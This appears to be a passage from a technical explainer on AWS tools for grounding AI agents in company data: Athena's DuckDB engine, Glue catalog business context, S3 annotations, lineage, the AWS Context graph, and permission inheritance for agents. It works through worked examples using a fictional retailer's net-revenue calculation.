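Scales starts every query on one machine. If that machine hasn't finished after a short delay, Athena also starts a distributed version, uses whichever result comes first and cancels the other run. To total five years of sales by region, for example, each worker in the distributed version adds up the orders in its own files and writes the subtotals to shared storage. A second round of tasks then adds up the subtotals for each region. If a worker fails, Athena can repeat just that worker's task. Mullins says the drawback is the extra reading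 and writing of intermediate results.

### The speed and cost claims

DuckLabs tested Scales on 100 TB of data from TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's records. GeekRadar's *DuckDB comes to Amazon Athena. A single machine gets a head start* (2026) reports that one query took 37.5 seconds on 64 workers, each with 32 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The time fell to 21.1 seconds with 128 workers and 11.1 seconds with 256. Quadrupling the workers made the query 3.4 times as fast and used about 18% more total worker time. That is good scaling, but the query only summarizes one large table, which is among the easiest jobs to divide, and the test didn't include the old engine.

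In *亚马逊云科技全面选择DuckDB，赋能Agentic时代的数据分析*, a Chinese release carried by PR Newswire, AWS separately claims that Athena with DuckDB is up to twice as fast as the old engine, version 3, and that for queries on 100 GB or more it costs up to 50% less. Neither the release's key points nor GeekRadar's account gives the queries, the dataset or the number of runs.

"Up to" describes the best case, so the claim would be true if one query ran twice as fast, forty ran 10% faster and a few ran slower. The fastest query may not be the cheapest, and the cost claim doesn't cover queries under 100 GB, which probably make up most of what agents run. Mullins notes that PostHog, a product analytics company, announced in November that it was moving its data warehouse from DuckDB to a modified version of Trino. That was before Scales came out, but it is a reason to test before switching.

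Suppose a retailer has five years of orders in 1 TB of Parquet, and the date, region and amount columns make up a fifth of it. A query on those columns reads 0.2 TB, which costs $1.00 at $5 per TB. In AWS's best case, the query would cost $0.50. The $5 price predates the DuckDB preview, so the retailer would need to check how AWS bills the new engine. If AWS still charges $5 per TB, DuckDB would have to read half as much data to halve the bill, however fast it ran.

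The way the agent writes its SQL can affect cost more than the choice of engine. If it selects every column, Athena reads the full terabyte and the same question costs $5.00.

### Agents that explore

An agent investigating a fall in sales might run 200 such queries in an afternoon. They would cost $200 if it chose its columns carefully and $1,000 if it didn't. MotherDuck found that agents ran 29 times more queries than people in a one-month sample of its customers' activity. MotherDuck, a DuckDB company, sells to agent users, and its customers probably use agents more than most, but even a much smaller ratio would make a budget based on human analysts too small.

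Athena lets administrators limit how much data a single query or a whole workgroup can process. A limit of 0.3 TB per query would allow the careful version of the retailer's query and stop the careless one.

For busy periods, a company can reserve capacity and pay by time instead of by the amount of data read. In AWS's pricing example, enough capacity for 20 queries at once costs $12 for 15 minutes. The agent's 200 queries would fit in that time if each took no more than 90 seconds, which would save $188. AWS lowered the minimum reservation to one minute (*Amazon Athena now supports 1-minute reservations and 4 DPU minimum capacity*, 2026), so the company doesn't have to keep paying long after the queries finish.

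Running most of the queries outside Athena may be cheaper still. With the new Athena extension, a copy of DuckDB on the agent's own machine can send one query to Athena and keep the result. The agent could spend $1.00 on a query that returns a table of daily sales by region, then explore that table locally with no further Athena charges. It would need to query Athena again only for details missing from the table, such as which customers stopped buying.

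## Attaching business meaning to files and tables

An agent that doesn't know about returns or test accounts reports $1.2 million whichever engine adds up the orders. S3 annotations suit knowledge about individual files, but the fictional company's orders are in tables, so its rule about test accounts belongs in the Glue Data Catalog.

AWS (2026) announced the catalog features on 17 June 2026 as a way to ground agents in "trusted definitions rather than inferred context". The features were in preview then and probably still are. AWS's *Adding business context* carried a preview notice in late August, and AWS doesn't appear to have announced general availability since. The notice lists Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and Ireland as the preview regions. Only Ohio also has the Aurora branching preview, so a team that wants to try both in one region would need to use Ohio.

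### Choosing tables and owners

Few companies have time to describe every table and column. If the example company has 400 tables with 15 columns each, and describing a column takes five minutes, the whole job would take 500 hours. Its query logs might show that agents send most queries to just 12 tables, whose columns would take 15 hours to describe. A rarely used table may still be worth describing if a mistake would be expensive, as with a table of tax rates.

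Each table on the list then needs a data steward. For net revenue, this should be someone in finance. The engineers who built the orders table know how the checkout fills in the amount column, but they don't decide whether returned goods count as revenue.

### Writing a catalog entry

Tables and columns appear in the catalog automatically once someone registers them, but without their business meaning. The steward can add some of that meaning with a glossary term, which is a business concept with an agreed definition. Glue stores a short and a long definition for each term, and the steward can link one term to many tables. AWS's *Create and manage business glossaries* recommends that a term for a revenue metric cover how to calculate the metric, which data sources it uses and how to interpret it.

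Suppose the company adopted the coding agent's design that adds an `is_test` column to the orders table. A poor catalog entry for the amount column would be:

> Order amount.

This only repeats the column's name. A useful entry would be:

> This column holds the value of the order in US dollars when the customer placed it, before sales tax. It includes test orders and goods that customers later returned, so its total is not net revenue. Net revenue is the total excluding rows where `is_test` is true, minus the refunds in the returns table for the remaining orders. Owner: revenue accounting. Last checked: 1 December 2026.

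The warning that the total isn't net revenue is probably the most valuable part, since an agent looking for revenue is likely to find this column. The word "remaining" also matters, because without it an agent could subtract a returned test order twice.

The owner and the date are better stored in custom metadata fields than in a sentence. A steward defines a template for these fields, which AWS calls a form, and fills it in for a table or a single column. An example in AWS's *Attaching forms* marks one column as sensitive personal data. Search can filter on form fields, so a steward could list every column that belongs to revenue accounting.

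Some companies have already done part of this work in Amazon SageMaker Catalog, a separate AWS product for finding and governing data. Stewards can use it to attach forms and formatted documentation to columns, as AWS's *Enhanced data discovery in Amazon SageMaker Catalog with custom metadata forms* describes, so these companies may already have much of the text.

### Linking rules and example queries

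Even with a good definition, the agent still has to write the SQL. A skill asset is a catalog entry that points to longer instructions, such as a text file in S3, a document in a Git repository or a wiki page. For net revenue, these instructions could include a tested query and the cutoff date that keeps agents from counting the same orders in both Aurora and the data lake.

The steward links the skill to the orders and returns tables. An agent that retrieves either table's entry finds the link, fetches the skill file and loads its text into the context window. AWS's *Skill assets for AI agents* advises keeping skills concise, since a 40-page finance manual would take up room that the agent needs for query results. The agent also needs permission to open the file. If the file is in a storage bucket that the agent can't read, the agent can find the skill but can't load its instructions.

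AWS supplies a few skills, including one for querying S3, but they can't contain a customer's own business rules. During the preview, customers can't restrict access to individual catalog entries, so stewards should keep confidential information out of those entries.

### Testing the search

Agents find tables through the Glue Search API, which ranks results by how closely their meaning matches the request. In an AWS example, a search for "customer purchases" returns a table called Customer Sales Transactions. Classmethod's *I tried out AWS Glue Data Catalog's new support for business context* (2026) explains that the search uses a table's descriptions and business context rather than its name. A table that nobody has described may therefore be hard to find.

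To test this, the team could collect 20 questions that staff have asked, write down which table should answer each one, and check whether it appears in the top five results. If 14 pass, some of the other six may have failed because people use words missing from the entries, such as "turnover" for revenue, and the steward can add those words. Others may have failed because an old backup of the orders table ranks above the live one. Similarity in meaning doesn't show which copy is authoritative, so the team should mark the backup clearly or remove it from the catalog. Agents can also limit a search to tables with a particular glossary term.

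A successful search can still lead to the wrong data. AWS's tutorial *Getting started with business context in the Data Catalog* defines an active user as someone who has logged in within the last 30 days, then links that term to a table of sales transactions. A search for "active users" therefore returns the sales table, which probably contains no logins. This is only a tutorial example, but a hurried data steward could make the same mistake, so someone should open each table that a test search returns and check that it can answer the question.

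The tutorial also uses the command `search`, but AWS's later reference lists `search-assets` instead. Teams that automate these tests should expect more such changes while the feature is in preview.

### Annotating files in S3

Much of a company's knowledge is in files that never become tables, such as contracts, scanned receipts and policy documents. An S3 annotation is a named piece of text attached to one of these files. It can be a plain summary or structured data such as JSON. Each version of a file can have up to 1,000 annotations of up to 1 MiB each, or about 1 GB in total.

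S3 already had object tags, but a file can have only ten, and each value is limited to 256 characters. Tags can still do some things that annotations can't. For example, administrators can write access rules based on tags, so a "confidential" tag can help restrict who can open a file.

Programs add annotations after uploading the file and can change them without uploading it again. Suppose the company's returns policy is a PDF, and an agent adds a summary as an annotation that includes the 30-day return period. If the company extends the period to 60 days and uploads a new PDF under the same name, the new version starts with no annotations, so the agent has to write another summary.

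An agent can also annotate the wrong version of a file. If a colleague replaces the PDF while the agent is still summarizing the old one, the agent could attach "30 days" to the 60-day policy. To prevent this, the agent can include a fingerprint of the file it read in its request, and S3 will reject the annotation if the current file doesn't match.

AWS's *Annotating your objects* describes two more ways to lose annotations. First, S3 keeps no history of them, so overwritten or deleted annotations can't be recovered, even in a bucket that keeps old versions of files. Second, copying a file can leave its annotations behind. AWS's launch post, *Amazon S3 annotations*, says that copying a file also copies its annotations, but AWS's command-line tool omits them by default for files larger than about 8 MB because it copies those in parts. A command option includes them. It's safest to keep the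 original text somewhere else, such as Git, and attach it with a script.

For the same reasons, annotations are a poor place to explain a table in the data lake. Compaction replaces the table's files, and annotations on the old files wouldn't carry over to the new ones. The catalog entry describes the table as a whole and remains after compaction.

An agent that has already identified the file it needs can read that file's annotations directly. Before agents can search annotations across many files, the company has to turn on annotation tables. S3 then copies each annotation into a row of an Iceberg table, which agents can query through Athena or, in ordinary language, through AWS's MCP server for S3 Tables. For example, an agent could list every supplier contract whose annotation gives a renewal date in January. New annotations take up to about an hour to appear in the table, and existing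 ones can take several hours to days when the company first turns the feature on. So an agent that acts on a policy minutes after it changes should read the annotation on the file instead of the table.

Agents can read an archived file's annotations without paying to restore the file. AWS always charges the standard S3 storage rate for annotations, so long ones may cost more to keep than a small archived file.

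### Tracing net revenue through two tables

Lineage helps when a figure doesn't match its definition. Suppose a Spark job calculates net revenue each night and writes it to a results table, and an agent reads $1.03 million from that table instead of the expected $1.0 million.

The lineage record leads from the results table to the job, and from the job to the orders and returns tables. An engineer checks both tables. The orders total is correct at $1.15 million, excluding test orders. But the returns table shows $120,000 of refunds instead of $150,000, because its last successful update was three days before the quarter ended. The missing $30,000 explains the difference. Without lineage, the engineer would first have had to find out which of the company's jobs produced the figure.

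Lineage identifies the job's inputs, so the record would look the same if the job had read both tables but failed to exclude test orders. Somebody still has to compare the calculation with the definition. Lineage also covers only the history of the data, not which tables an agent consulted for a particular answer.

According to AWS, an earlier connection between SageMaker Catalog and Glue crawlers, programs that scan stored data and register what they find, already recorded lineage automatically for data in S3 and DynamoDB. The re:Invent preview, according to Lagonsin, adds metadata from AWS's storage, streaming, database, analytics and machine learning services to the Glue Data Catalog. It also brings in lineage from Spark jobs on EMR and Glue, model training in SageMaker AI, Databricks' Unity Catalog and Snowflake's Horizon.

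The outside catalogs could be most useful to companies that use several vendors. If the invented company cleaned its returns data in Databricks before sending it to AWS, a lineage record that began at AWS would show only that the returns table arrived with three days missing. If the record also included the Databricks lineage, the engineer could find the step that stopped. A trial should check whether the preview traces individual columns or only whole tables. It should also test what happens when an analyst downloads the returns, corrects them in a spreadsheet and uploads the result, because automatic lineage often breaks at a step like that.

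### Outdated and conflicting entries

An outdated entry can do more harm than a missing one. An agent that finds no currency listed for the amount column might check or ask, but one that reads "US dollars" has no reason to do either. Suppose the company starts selling in Canada and stores those orders in Canadian dollars. If a Canadian dollar is worth 70 US cents, an agent that uses the old entry overstates revenue by US$30,000 for every 100,000 Canadian dollars of sales.

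AWS advises reviewing skills whenever someone renames a column, retires a table or changes a metric. This is easiest during the change itself, so an engineer's pull request could include the new catalog text along with the migration. Lineage helps by showing which other tables depend on the one that changed. A regular search for entries with an old "last checked" date would catch some missed updates. Edits to glossary terms take effect immediately, as AWS notes, so a second person should read an important definition before the steward saves it.

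Conflicting definitions are harder to fix because both may be reasonable. Finance subtracts refunds for orders placed during the quarter, which gives $1.0 million. Sales might subtract all refunds paid during the quarter, including those for older orders. If those refunds total $170,000, sales gets $980,000. If the glossary calls both figures "net revenue", the agent has to pick one. It's better to give them different names and state in both entries which one to use when the user doesn't specify.

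AWS announced in *New business metadata features in Amazon SageMaker Catalog to improve discoverability* that SageMaker Catalog can require teams to use approved glossary terms when they publish data. This stops each department from inventing its own label, though finance and sales may still disagree about what a label means.

All this takes a lot of work. AWS's *Automating data classification in Amazon SageMaker Catalog using an AI agent* calls manual tagging unreliable and unable to scale, and describes governance teams that spend more time making metadata consistent than governing data. AWS had reason to stress the burden because it was promoting an agent that does the tagging, but the burden seems real given the arithmetic for 400 tables. Hand-written catalog entries can go out of date just as hand-written prompts do, though a steward has only one entry to correct.

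Automation helps most with the parts of an entry that are visible in the data. A language model could, within minutes, draft descriptions for the 180 columns in the most-used tables, and it would probably recognize a column of dates or email addresses. But from the amount column's name and contents, it might produce little more than "Order amount", and the steward would still have to explain the returns and test orders.

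## Building and maintaining a context graph with AWS Context

Even if the invented company's steward has described the orders table, defined net revenue and written down the rule on test orders, an agent that searches the catalog can find one of these entries and miss the others. AWS Context links them in a graph, so an agent that finds the net revenue definition can also reach the tables and rules it depends on. Connecting company data to agents in this way has usually been custom work, according to *AWS enters the context layer race* (2026).

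The technology behind AWS Context comes from Amazon Quick, AWS's AI assistant for office workers. Quick builds a graph for each user, covering the people, projects, organizations and events in that person's work, according to AWS's *Knowledge graph*. AWS Context instead builds one graph for a whole organization, which Quick's agents can also use once the organization turns it on.

### Connecting sources and inferring links

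AWS Context reads tables and documents where they already are, so the company doesn't have to copy its orders into a new database. Stewards should also be able to reuse what they have written in the Glue Data Catalog, because the graph works with it. *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* (Shimmin, 2026) lists the catalog and Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base as the initial connections, so documents probably reach the graph through the knowledge base.

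The service then infers entities, such as customers and contracts, and the relationships between them. In Shimmin's example, it links a customer record in Aurora to a transaction log in DynamoDB and a contract PDF in S3. It also infers join paths, the columns that connect rows in one table to rows in another.

In its June post, AWS described the results of this step but not the method. The service might compare column names, sample the data, read old queries or give all of this to a language model. AWS also did not explain how the service decides whether a link is likely enough to propose.

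The method matters because each one makes a different kind of mistake. Suppose the service compares the values in pairs of columns. The returns table has 50,000 rows, and every number in its `order_id` column also appears in the orders table, which suggests a link. But the returns also have their own numbers, from 1 to 50,000. If the company numbered its orders from 1 to 400,000, every return number matches an order number too. A service that compared only values would find two perfect matches, and one of them would wrongly link return 17 to order 17.

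Column names would probably be enough in this case. In a Database Blog post about a related task, drafting an ontology, AWS recommends combining several kinds of evidence. A language model examines table structures, value distributions and any undocumented relationships in the data, and experts then check what it proposes. AWS Context may work similarly, but AWS hasn't confirmed this.

A company can test the inference without knowing how it works. Its analysts could list 30 joins they use regularly, then check which ones the service finds. If it finds 24 and also proposes 10 false links, the stewards will have to add the six missing joins by hand and reject about 30% of the proposals.

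### Reviewing links and adding rules

Stewards review the inferred relationships in a web console and promote trusted ones to production. They can also attach definitions and rules for using the data.

The steward would first check that the link between returns and orders uses `order_id`, then check whether one order can have several returns, because this changes how an agent should write its query. The steward could also count the returns that match no order. A handful might be typing errors, but several thousand would suggest that the orders table is missing data for some period or that the link is wrong.

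If the service proposed an average of five links for each of the company's 400 tables, a steward would have 2,000 links to review. At three minutes each, that would take 100 hours, while reviewing only the links for the 12 most-used tables would take three hours. The shorter review may well produce a better graph, because a steward who has to approve 2,000 links will probably start approving them without looking.

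Inference cannot settle a disagreement between departments, such as the one between finance and sales over net revenue. Shimmin describes a companion product, the Context Ontology Accelerator, that finds these contradictions and requires a person to resolve them before the relationships go into production.

Stewards also need to see why the service proposed a link. According to AWS, Amazon Quick's personal graph lists the files and messages behind each entity and lets the user delete an entity along with all its relationships. Quick users can't undo a deletion. If a shared graph worked the same way, one mistaken deletion could remove the definition of net revenue for 30 agents, so a company should check whether it can restore deleted items before giving many people editing rights.

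### Answering the net-revenue question

A small graph is enough for the finance director's question. The labels on the links are invented for this example.

| From | Link | To | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term "net revenue" | has the definition | Finance's definition | Steward |
| Finance's definition | adds up | `amount` in the orders table | Steward |
| Finance's definition | subtracts | `refund` in the returns table | Steward |
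| Returns table | joins on `order_id` | Orders table | AWS Context, then steward |
| Orders table | leaves out | Test accounts, where `is_test` is true | Steward |

The director asks the agent for last quarter's net revenue. The agent calls AWS Context through either its search API or MCP. Engineers build the API call into the agent's code, while MCP lets the agent choose the search from a list of tools. Agents that run outside AWS's agent platform can use both.

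The search matches the question to the term "net revenue". The links lead from there to finance's definition, the two tables, the column that joins them and the rule on test accounts. All of this might take up 200 words in the agent's context window. The agent hasn't read a single order yet, but it has what it needs to write the query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.refund, 0)) AS net_revenue
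FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN (
  SELECT order_id, SUM(refund) AS refund
  FROM returns
  GROUP BY order_id
) r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.is_test = false
  AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.ordered_at < '2026-10-01';
```

The agent runs this in Aurora, with the director's permissions, and gets $1.0 million. It could then reply:

> Net revenue for July to September 2026 was $1.0 million ($1.15 million in orders minus $150,000 in refunds). This follows finance's definition, last checked on 1 December, and excludes test accounts. The data comes from the orders and returns tables.

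The part of the query in parentheses adds up the refunds for each order before the join. Suppose a customer spends $200 and returns two items on different days, for refunds of $40 and $30. If the agent joined the two tables directly, the order would appear twice, once beside each refund, and the customer's total would be $330 instead of $130.

So an agent can have the right join path and still get the wrong answer. Shimmin argues that browsing approved entities through MCP saves a model from guessing at SQL. The model no longer has to guess which tables to use or how they connect, but in this example it still has to write the SQL. For important figures, the agent can start from the tested query in the steward's skill file.

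Lagonsin reports that each result from AWS Context can be traced to its source. AWS gives the example of an AI agent that cites the policy clause behind its decision on a water damage insurance claim. Citations help the director check that the agent used finance's definition, but they wouldn't reveal the double counting, because the agent would cite the same two tables whether or not it double counted. An answer that includes the SQL is easier to check.

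### How this differs from searching for similar text

Many companies already give their agents documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typical system splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

For the director's question, such a system might return finance's definition, last year's board report and a sales memo that subtracts a different set of refunds. All of them are about net revenue. The wiki page on test accounts might only explain that engineers place orders to check the payment page and that the warehouse never ships them. The page has little in common with the question, so it could rank fortieth. An agent that reads the top five passages would miss it and report $1.05 million.

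The rule is three links away from the term "net revenue" in the graph, no matter how different their wording is. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases GraphRAG* similarly argues that answers drawn from documents may be incomplete if the system hasn't mapped the context the documents share. GraphRAG, which AWS first previewed in 2024, adds a graph to passage retrieval. AWS Context also combines the two approaches, matching text by meaning and then following links across tables and documents, according to Caylent's *AWS Context*.

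An agent using basic RAG can find the orders table and then search again for rules about that table, and a good model often will. Shimmin's broader claim that basic RAG breaks down every time an agent has to carry out complex business operations therefore seems too strong. The graph helps most when the agent has no reason to suspect that a rule exists.

In a survey by Shimmin's firm, Futurum, 59.4% of companies' RAG systems offered only basic search or hybrid search, which usually combines keywords with meaning. Many companies could therefore improve their existing search before buying a graph. Passages of text also answer some questions better than a graph does. If the director asks why so many customers returned jackets in August, the answer is probably in the customers' emails, and a map of the tables won't contain it.

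### Learning from agents' queries

AWS Context also records which sources produce correct results, which join paths agents rely on, and which of the stewards' rules they apply. It ranks sources by how much agents use them and shares what one agent finds with the others.

Suppose a finance agent needs shipping costs and, after six failed queries, works out that the `cust_ref` column in the shipping table is the account number from the orders table. The next day, a logistics agent needs the same join and finds it with its first search. With 30 agents, that could save a lot of repeated work.

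It is less clear when a steward sees the new join. AWS wrote in June that other agents pick up such discoveries without anyone curating the graph again. In Caylent's reading, people still decide what goes into production, and the learning only affects ranking and reuse. These descriptions are compatible if an agent's discovery waits for approval before other agents can use it. If it doesn't, a new join could reach every agent before anyone reviews it.

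Part of this learning may also be unfinished. EconoTimes' *AWS Assembles Pieces of Enterprise AI Stack Around Context, Controls and Compute* (2026) lists agent feedback among the extensions still in preview, although Lagonsin's list of previews doesn't include it. A company that wants AWS Context mainly for the learning should check what the production version does.

### How a mistake could spread

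Donald Farmer, who runs the consultancy TreeHive Strategy, likes the idea of a graph that learns from use, but said in TechTarget's *AWS latest to introduce context layer for agentic AI* that it "assumes the agents are getting things right". Agents can follow incorrect join paths and use the wrong sources, and a graph that learned from them would pass their errors on to other agents, possibly without anyone noticing. Farmer wanted to know what feedback signals would correct this.

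If finance had written only "subtract refunds" in its definition, without saying which ones, some agents would match refunds to orders by order number, as finance wants, and get $1.0 million. Others would use the refund date, as sales does, and get $980,000.

By chance, six of the first ten queries use the refund date and four use the order number. If the service ranks the two methods by use, and agents choose the top-ranked one 90% of the time, then after another 100 queries the totals will be about 96 and 14. The wrong method now has 87% of the use, which looks like strong evidence for it, even though nobody has checked the answers. Caylent also warns that a popular but wrong join path can reinforce itself.

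The outcome could be different if the service ranked by correct results instead, but AWS didn't define a correct result in its June post. A query running without an error is very weak evidence that its result is correct. A user accepting the answer is only slightly stronger evidence, since few people would question a figure that is 2% too low.

Steward review is AWS's main protection, and it should catch a plainly false link, such as the one between return numbers and order numbers. It is much less useful here because every refund does have a date that falls in a quarter. A steward who looked at the link by itself would be right to approve it, even though using it for this question is a mistake.

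Certified sources don't solve the problem either. Bobby George, 3M's chief information and digital officer, told AWS that the company traced every answer to a certified source during its preview. This would stop an agent from using an old backup of the orders table, but in the refund example both methods use the same two tables, which finance would certify.

Corrections from users are more promising. The bank BBVA tried AWS Context on questions about the risk that loan applicants will default, where a few specialists know most of the rules. Gregorio Blanco, its head of data for AI, said that the agent asks when something is undefined and learns from every correction, and that accuracy rose further after the corrections. An agent that asked which refunds to subtract would have avoided the earlier problem.

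But people can only correct errors they notice, and Farmer was partly concerned about errors that nobody notices. BBVA had specialists who could recognize a wrong answer, but most people who ask an agent a question can't. Users can also be wrong. If a sales manager changed $1.0 million to $980,000 and the change spread through the graph, finance's agents would get worse. It would be safer to apply a user's correction only to that user's own work and send the steward any change to a shared definition.

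AWS's protections therefore deal with false links and bad sources fairly well, but they don't fully answer Farmer. George Gilbert, whose framework for such systems EconoTimes describes, made a similar distinction when he said the system is "self-improving" but "not self-governing."

The company can reduce the risk by checking answers against a source independent of agents' behavior. Finance has already closed the quarter at $1.0 million, so a script could ask an agent the question every night and alert the steward if the answer differs. The same script could cover other questions with known answers.

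For everything else, someone can check a random sample. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. When the checker finds an error, the steward needs to know which other agents used the same join, because correcting the graph won't correct reports those agents have already written.

### Ontologies in preview

In the example graph, the steward attached the rule about test accounts to one orders table. If the company opened a shop and a Canadian website, each with its own orders table, the steward would have to attach the rule twice more, and might forget.

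An ontology can state the rule for a concept instead of for each table. It could define a test order as a kind of order and specify that revenue excludes test orders. The steward would then match each new table to the concept "order", and the rule would apply to it. AWS Context can import a company's own ontology in preview.

Software can also use an ontology to write queries for the agent. *Build a semantic layer for agentic AI on AWS with Stardog* describes a system in which the language model sends its request in SPARQL, a query language for graphs, and never writes SQL. Stardog's software then identifies the relevant sources, translates the request into SQL for each one and joins the rows on shared identifiers. With three orders tables, it could write all three queries from the same definition. This should prevent the double counting in the $200 example, provided someone set up the translation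 correctly.

It would be useful to know whether AWS Context will use ontologies this way or simply pass their contents to the agent. If the agent only gets the text, it can still misapply a rule.

AWS estimates in its Database Blog post that writing an ontology often takes months or years, with constant negotiation between departments, and that the result may no longer match the data. Its approach is to have a language model draft the first 80% from existing data and then question experts about the rest. The 80% appears to be a target rather than a measured result.

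This could save a lot of typing, but the rules left to the experts may include the most important ones, such as the one on test accounts. AWS also suggests using the same language model capabilities to write the ontology and to read it later. If a model's draft labels gross sales as net revenue, another copy of the model is unlikely to detect the error, so finance staff have to check the draft.

A small company probably doesn't need an ontology yet. If it has one orders table and two definitions of revenue, a few glossary terms will do the same job.

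### Snowflake and Databricks catalogs in preview

Another preview feature adds descriptions of a company's Snowflake or Databricks data to the graph. If the example company kept its product return records in Snowflake, the graph could show how they relate to the orders in Aurora.

The agent could find the returns table in the catalog, but to query it, the agent would still need a Snowflake account with the right permissions. It would also need either a tool that can query both systems or code that combines the results. The company should test this with a real question, because a successful search doesn't prove that the agent can get the data.

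Links between systems also need more careful review. Aurora can reject a return that refers to a missing order if both tables are in the same database, but not if one of them is in Snowflake. The identifiers may differ too. If Aurora stores an order as 10482 and Snowflake stores it as "WEB-10482", a join on the two columns finds no matches. With the left join in the earlier query, the agent would then subtract no refunds and report $1.15 million, with no error message.

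### Live data

Jake Dolezal, a data engineer at McKnight Consulting Group, criticized AWS's June announcements for concentrating on data lakes, warehouses and stored files. He told TechTarget that agents increasingly need live operational data. The production version of AWS Context covers Aurora, DynamoDB and RDS, AWS's managed service for several other relational databases. All three can hold live records, so AWS has addressed at least part of this criticism.

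Searching the graph before each query adds time. An extra second makes no difference for the director's question, but a payment check that must finish in 50 milliseconds may not have time for the search. In that case, an engineer should look up the rules beforehand and build them into the payment software.

The graph needs to change when the tables do, but not when a customer places an order, because the agent reads orders from the database. If an engineer renames `is_test` at 10:00 and the graph still has the old name at 10:05, the agent's query fails, which is easy to notice. It's worse if a new checkout stops filling in the column. Test orders then look like real ones, and the query runs normally but returns a revenue figure that is too high.

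A team can measure the delay by renaming a column in a test table and searching every minute until the new name appears. To catch the broken checkout, the team would need a separate alert for days when test orders fall to zero.

### The size of Amazon's own graph

Amazon has used an internal version for more than a year. AWS told Lagonsin's outlet that its graph has more than 9 million nodes, covers more than a million dashboards and datasets, and handles millions of queries a day. Shimmin gave the size as 10 million nodes in August, which may be a rounded figure. If every dashboard and dataset is one node, they make up only about a ninth of the graph, and the rest could be columns, business terms, documents or people.

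These figures suggest that capacity won't be a problem for most customers. The invented company has 400 tables with 15 columns each, so a graph with a node for every table and column would have 6,400 nodes. Amazon's has about 1,400 times as many. Even three million queries a day would average 35 a second, though peaks would be higher.

Size is much weaker evidence that the links are right. Amazon can also ask the engineers who built the service to fix a bad link, which a customer can't count on.

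### Price and regions

AWS's free offer covers only creating and storing the graph for data in supported AWS services. Before a company can set a budget, it needs AWS's prices for searches, document processing, and catalogs from Snowflake and Databricks.

The price of a search could matter most. If 30 agents each made 200 searches a day, they would make 120,000 in a month of 20 working days. Those searches would cost $120 at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand, or $1,200 at $10 per thousand. Searches might also save money if they stop agents from reading irrelevant tables. Amazon claims a tenfold improvement in token efficiency for its internal teams (tokens are the units of text model providers usually charge for), but Shimmin notes that Futurum hasn't verified the figure.

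Customers pay separately for the queries that agents run in Athena or Aurora after using the graph to find the data. AWS Context publishes its main metadata as Iceberg tables in S3, which makes the graph easier to inspect or move, but reading those tables with Athena adds to the bill. For a small company, the stewards' time may cost more than any of these charges. Three hours of review a month at $80 an hour is $240, twice the cost of the searches at the lower price.

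A company also needs to check that AWS Context is available in the region where it keeps its data. AWS Context is separate from the Glue Data Catalog preview, so its regions may differ. If company policy requires customer records to stay in Frankfurt, the company should also ask where AWS stores the graph, because column descriptions and contract summaries can contain confidential information too.

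## Limiting and auditing what agents can read

The invented company has a single context graph, but its employees aren't all allowed to read the same data. The finance director can see every order, while the manager of the West region can see only orders from the West. An agent that works for both has to stay within the access limits of whichever person it is serving.

In AWS Context, an agent inherits the permissions of the person it represents, so it can reach only the data available to that person, as Lagonsin reports. Donald Farmer, the consultant who worried about the graph learning from agents' mistakes, told TechTarget that this inheritance was the best idea in AWS's June announcement.

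### One request, from the director to the data

The director signs in and asks an agent for last quarter's net revenue. The agent sends a search to AWS Context, and IAM decides whether to allow it. According to AWS's *Processing the request context*, IAM considers the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource.

AWS wrote in June that each call is designed to inherit the user's permissions from IAM and from Lake Formation, AWS's service for controlling access to tables, columns and rows in a data lake. The agent can follow only the links those permissions allow, so the search returns only part of the graph.

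After the agent has finance's definition and the table names, more checks apply when it queries the tables. Lake Formation can filter what Athena returns from the lake, so the West manager could get the West's rows without the customers' email addresses. For the live orders in Aurora, IAM can control who logs in, but PostgreSQL's own rules determine which tables and rows that login can read.

Engineers therefore have to set the same limit twice. If they replicate the orders to Iceberg and forget to add Lake Formation rules, the manager's agent could see only West orders in Aurora but all orders in the lake. They also need to check whose permissions apply when they use DuckDB inside Aurora. Aurora's older feature for importing files from S3 uses a role shared by the whole cluster. If the DuckDB feature works the same way, S3 will apply the cluster's permissions no matter who asked the question.

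In Bedrock, an application can also send a user's ID with a retrieval request so that the results include only documents that user may read, according to AWS's *UserContext*. This separate check depends on the application sending the right ID.

| Step | What limits access | Where to look afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Searching AWS Context | The user's IAM and Lake Formation permissions | CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its services |
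| Calling a tool through AgentCore Gateway | The company's rules for agents | Gateway logs |
| Querying the data lake with Athena | IAM and Lake Formation | CloudTrail and Athena's query history |
| Querying Aurora | IAM or a password for the login, then PostgreSQL's rules | Aurora's database logs |

Even when all these limits work, they can lead to a wrong answer. If the West manager asks for the company's net revenue, a row filter removes the other regions without an error message, and the agent might report the West's $350,000 as the company total. If the manager can't read the returns table, the graph may hide it, and the agent may then fail to subtract returns. Agents should therefore state which data an answer covers.

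### The user's permissions or the agent's own

An agent that answers a question can use the access rights of the person who asked, but an agent that runs without a user's request, such as an overnight job, needs its own identity.

AWS previewed such identities at re:Invent. Many companies let several programs share one role, so an intruder who takes over one program gets the access of all of them. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), the new feature gives each running program its own short-lived credentials, using an open identity standard called SPIFFE. A credential can be a signed token, which lasts at most an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours unless an administrator sets a shorter period. The preview is free in AWS's commercial regions and works with AgentCore.

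AWS says an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent often needs much less. If the director can read 400 tables but the revenue agent needs 12, the agent should get only those 12. If the West manager can read only five of the 12, the agent should get only those five when it works for the manager. KBY Technologies points out that giving an agent a separate identity helps little if its permissions are broad.

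A scheduled agent can also expose restricted data when it shares its results. For example, if it reads every region's orders overnight and saves a report in a shared folder, the West manager can open the report and see data from other regions. Lake Formation's row filter doesn't apply to the saved file, so the report needs its own access rule.

AgentCore Gateway also doesn't pass the caller's identity to tools by default, according to Teleport, a company that sells access controls. When a tool runs on Lambda, AWS's service for small programs, the request it receives identifies AgentCore but not the user. All users then share the tool's role, which gives some too much access or others too little.

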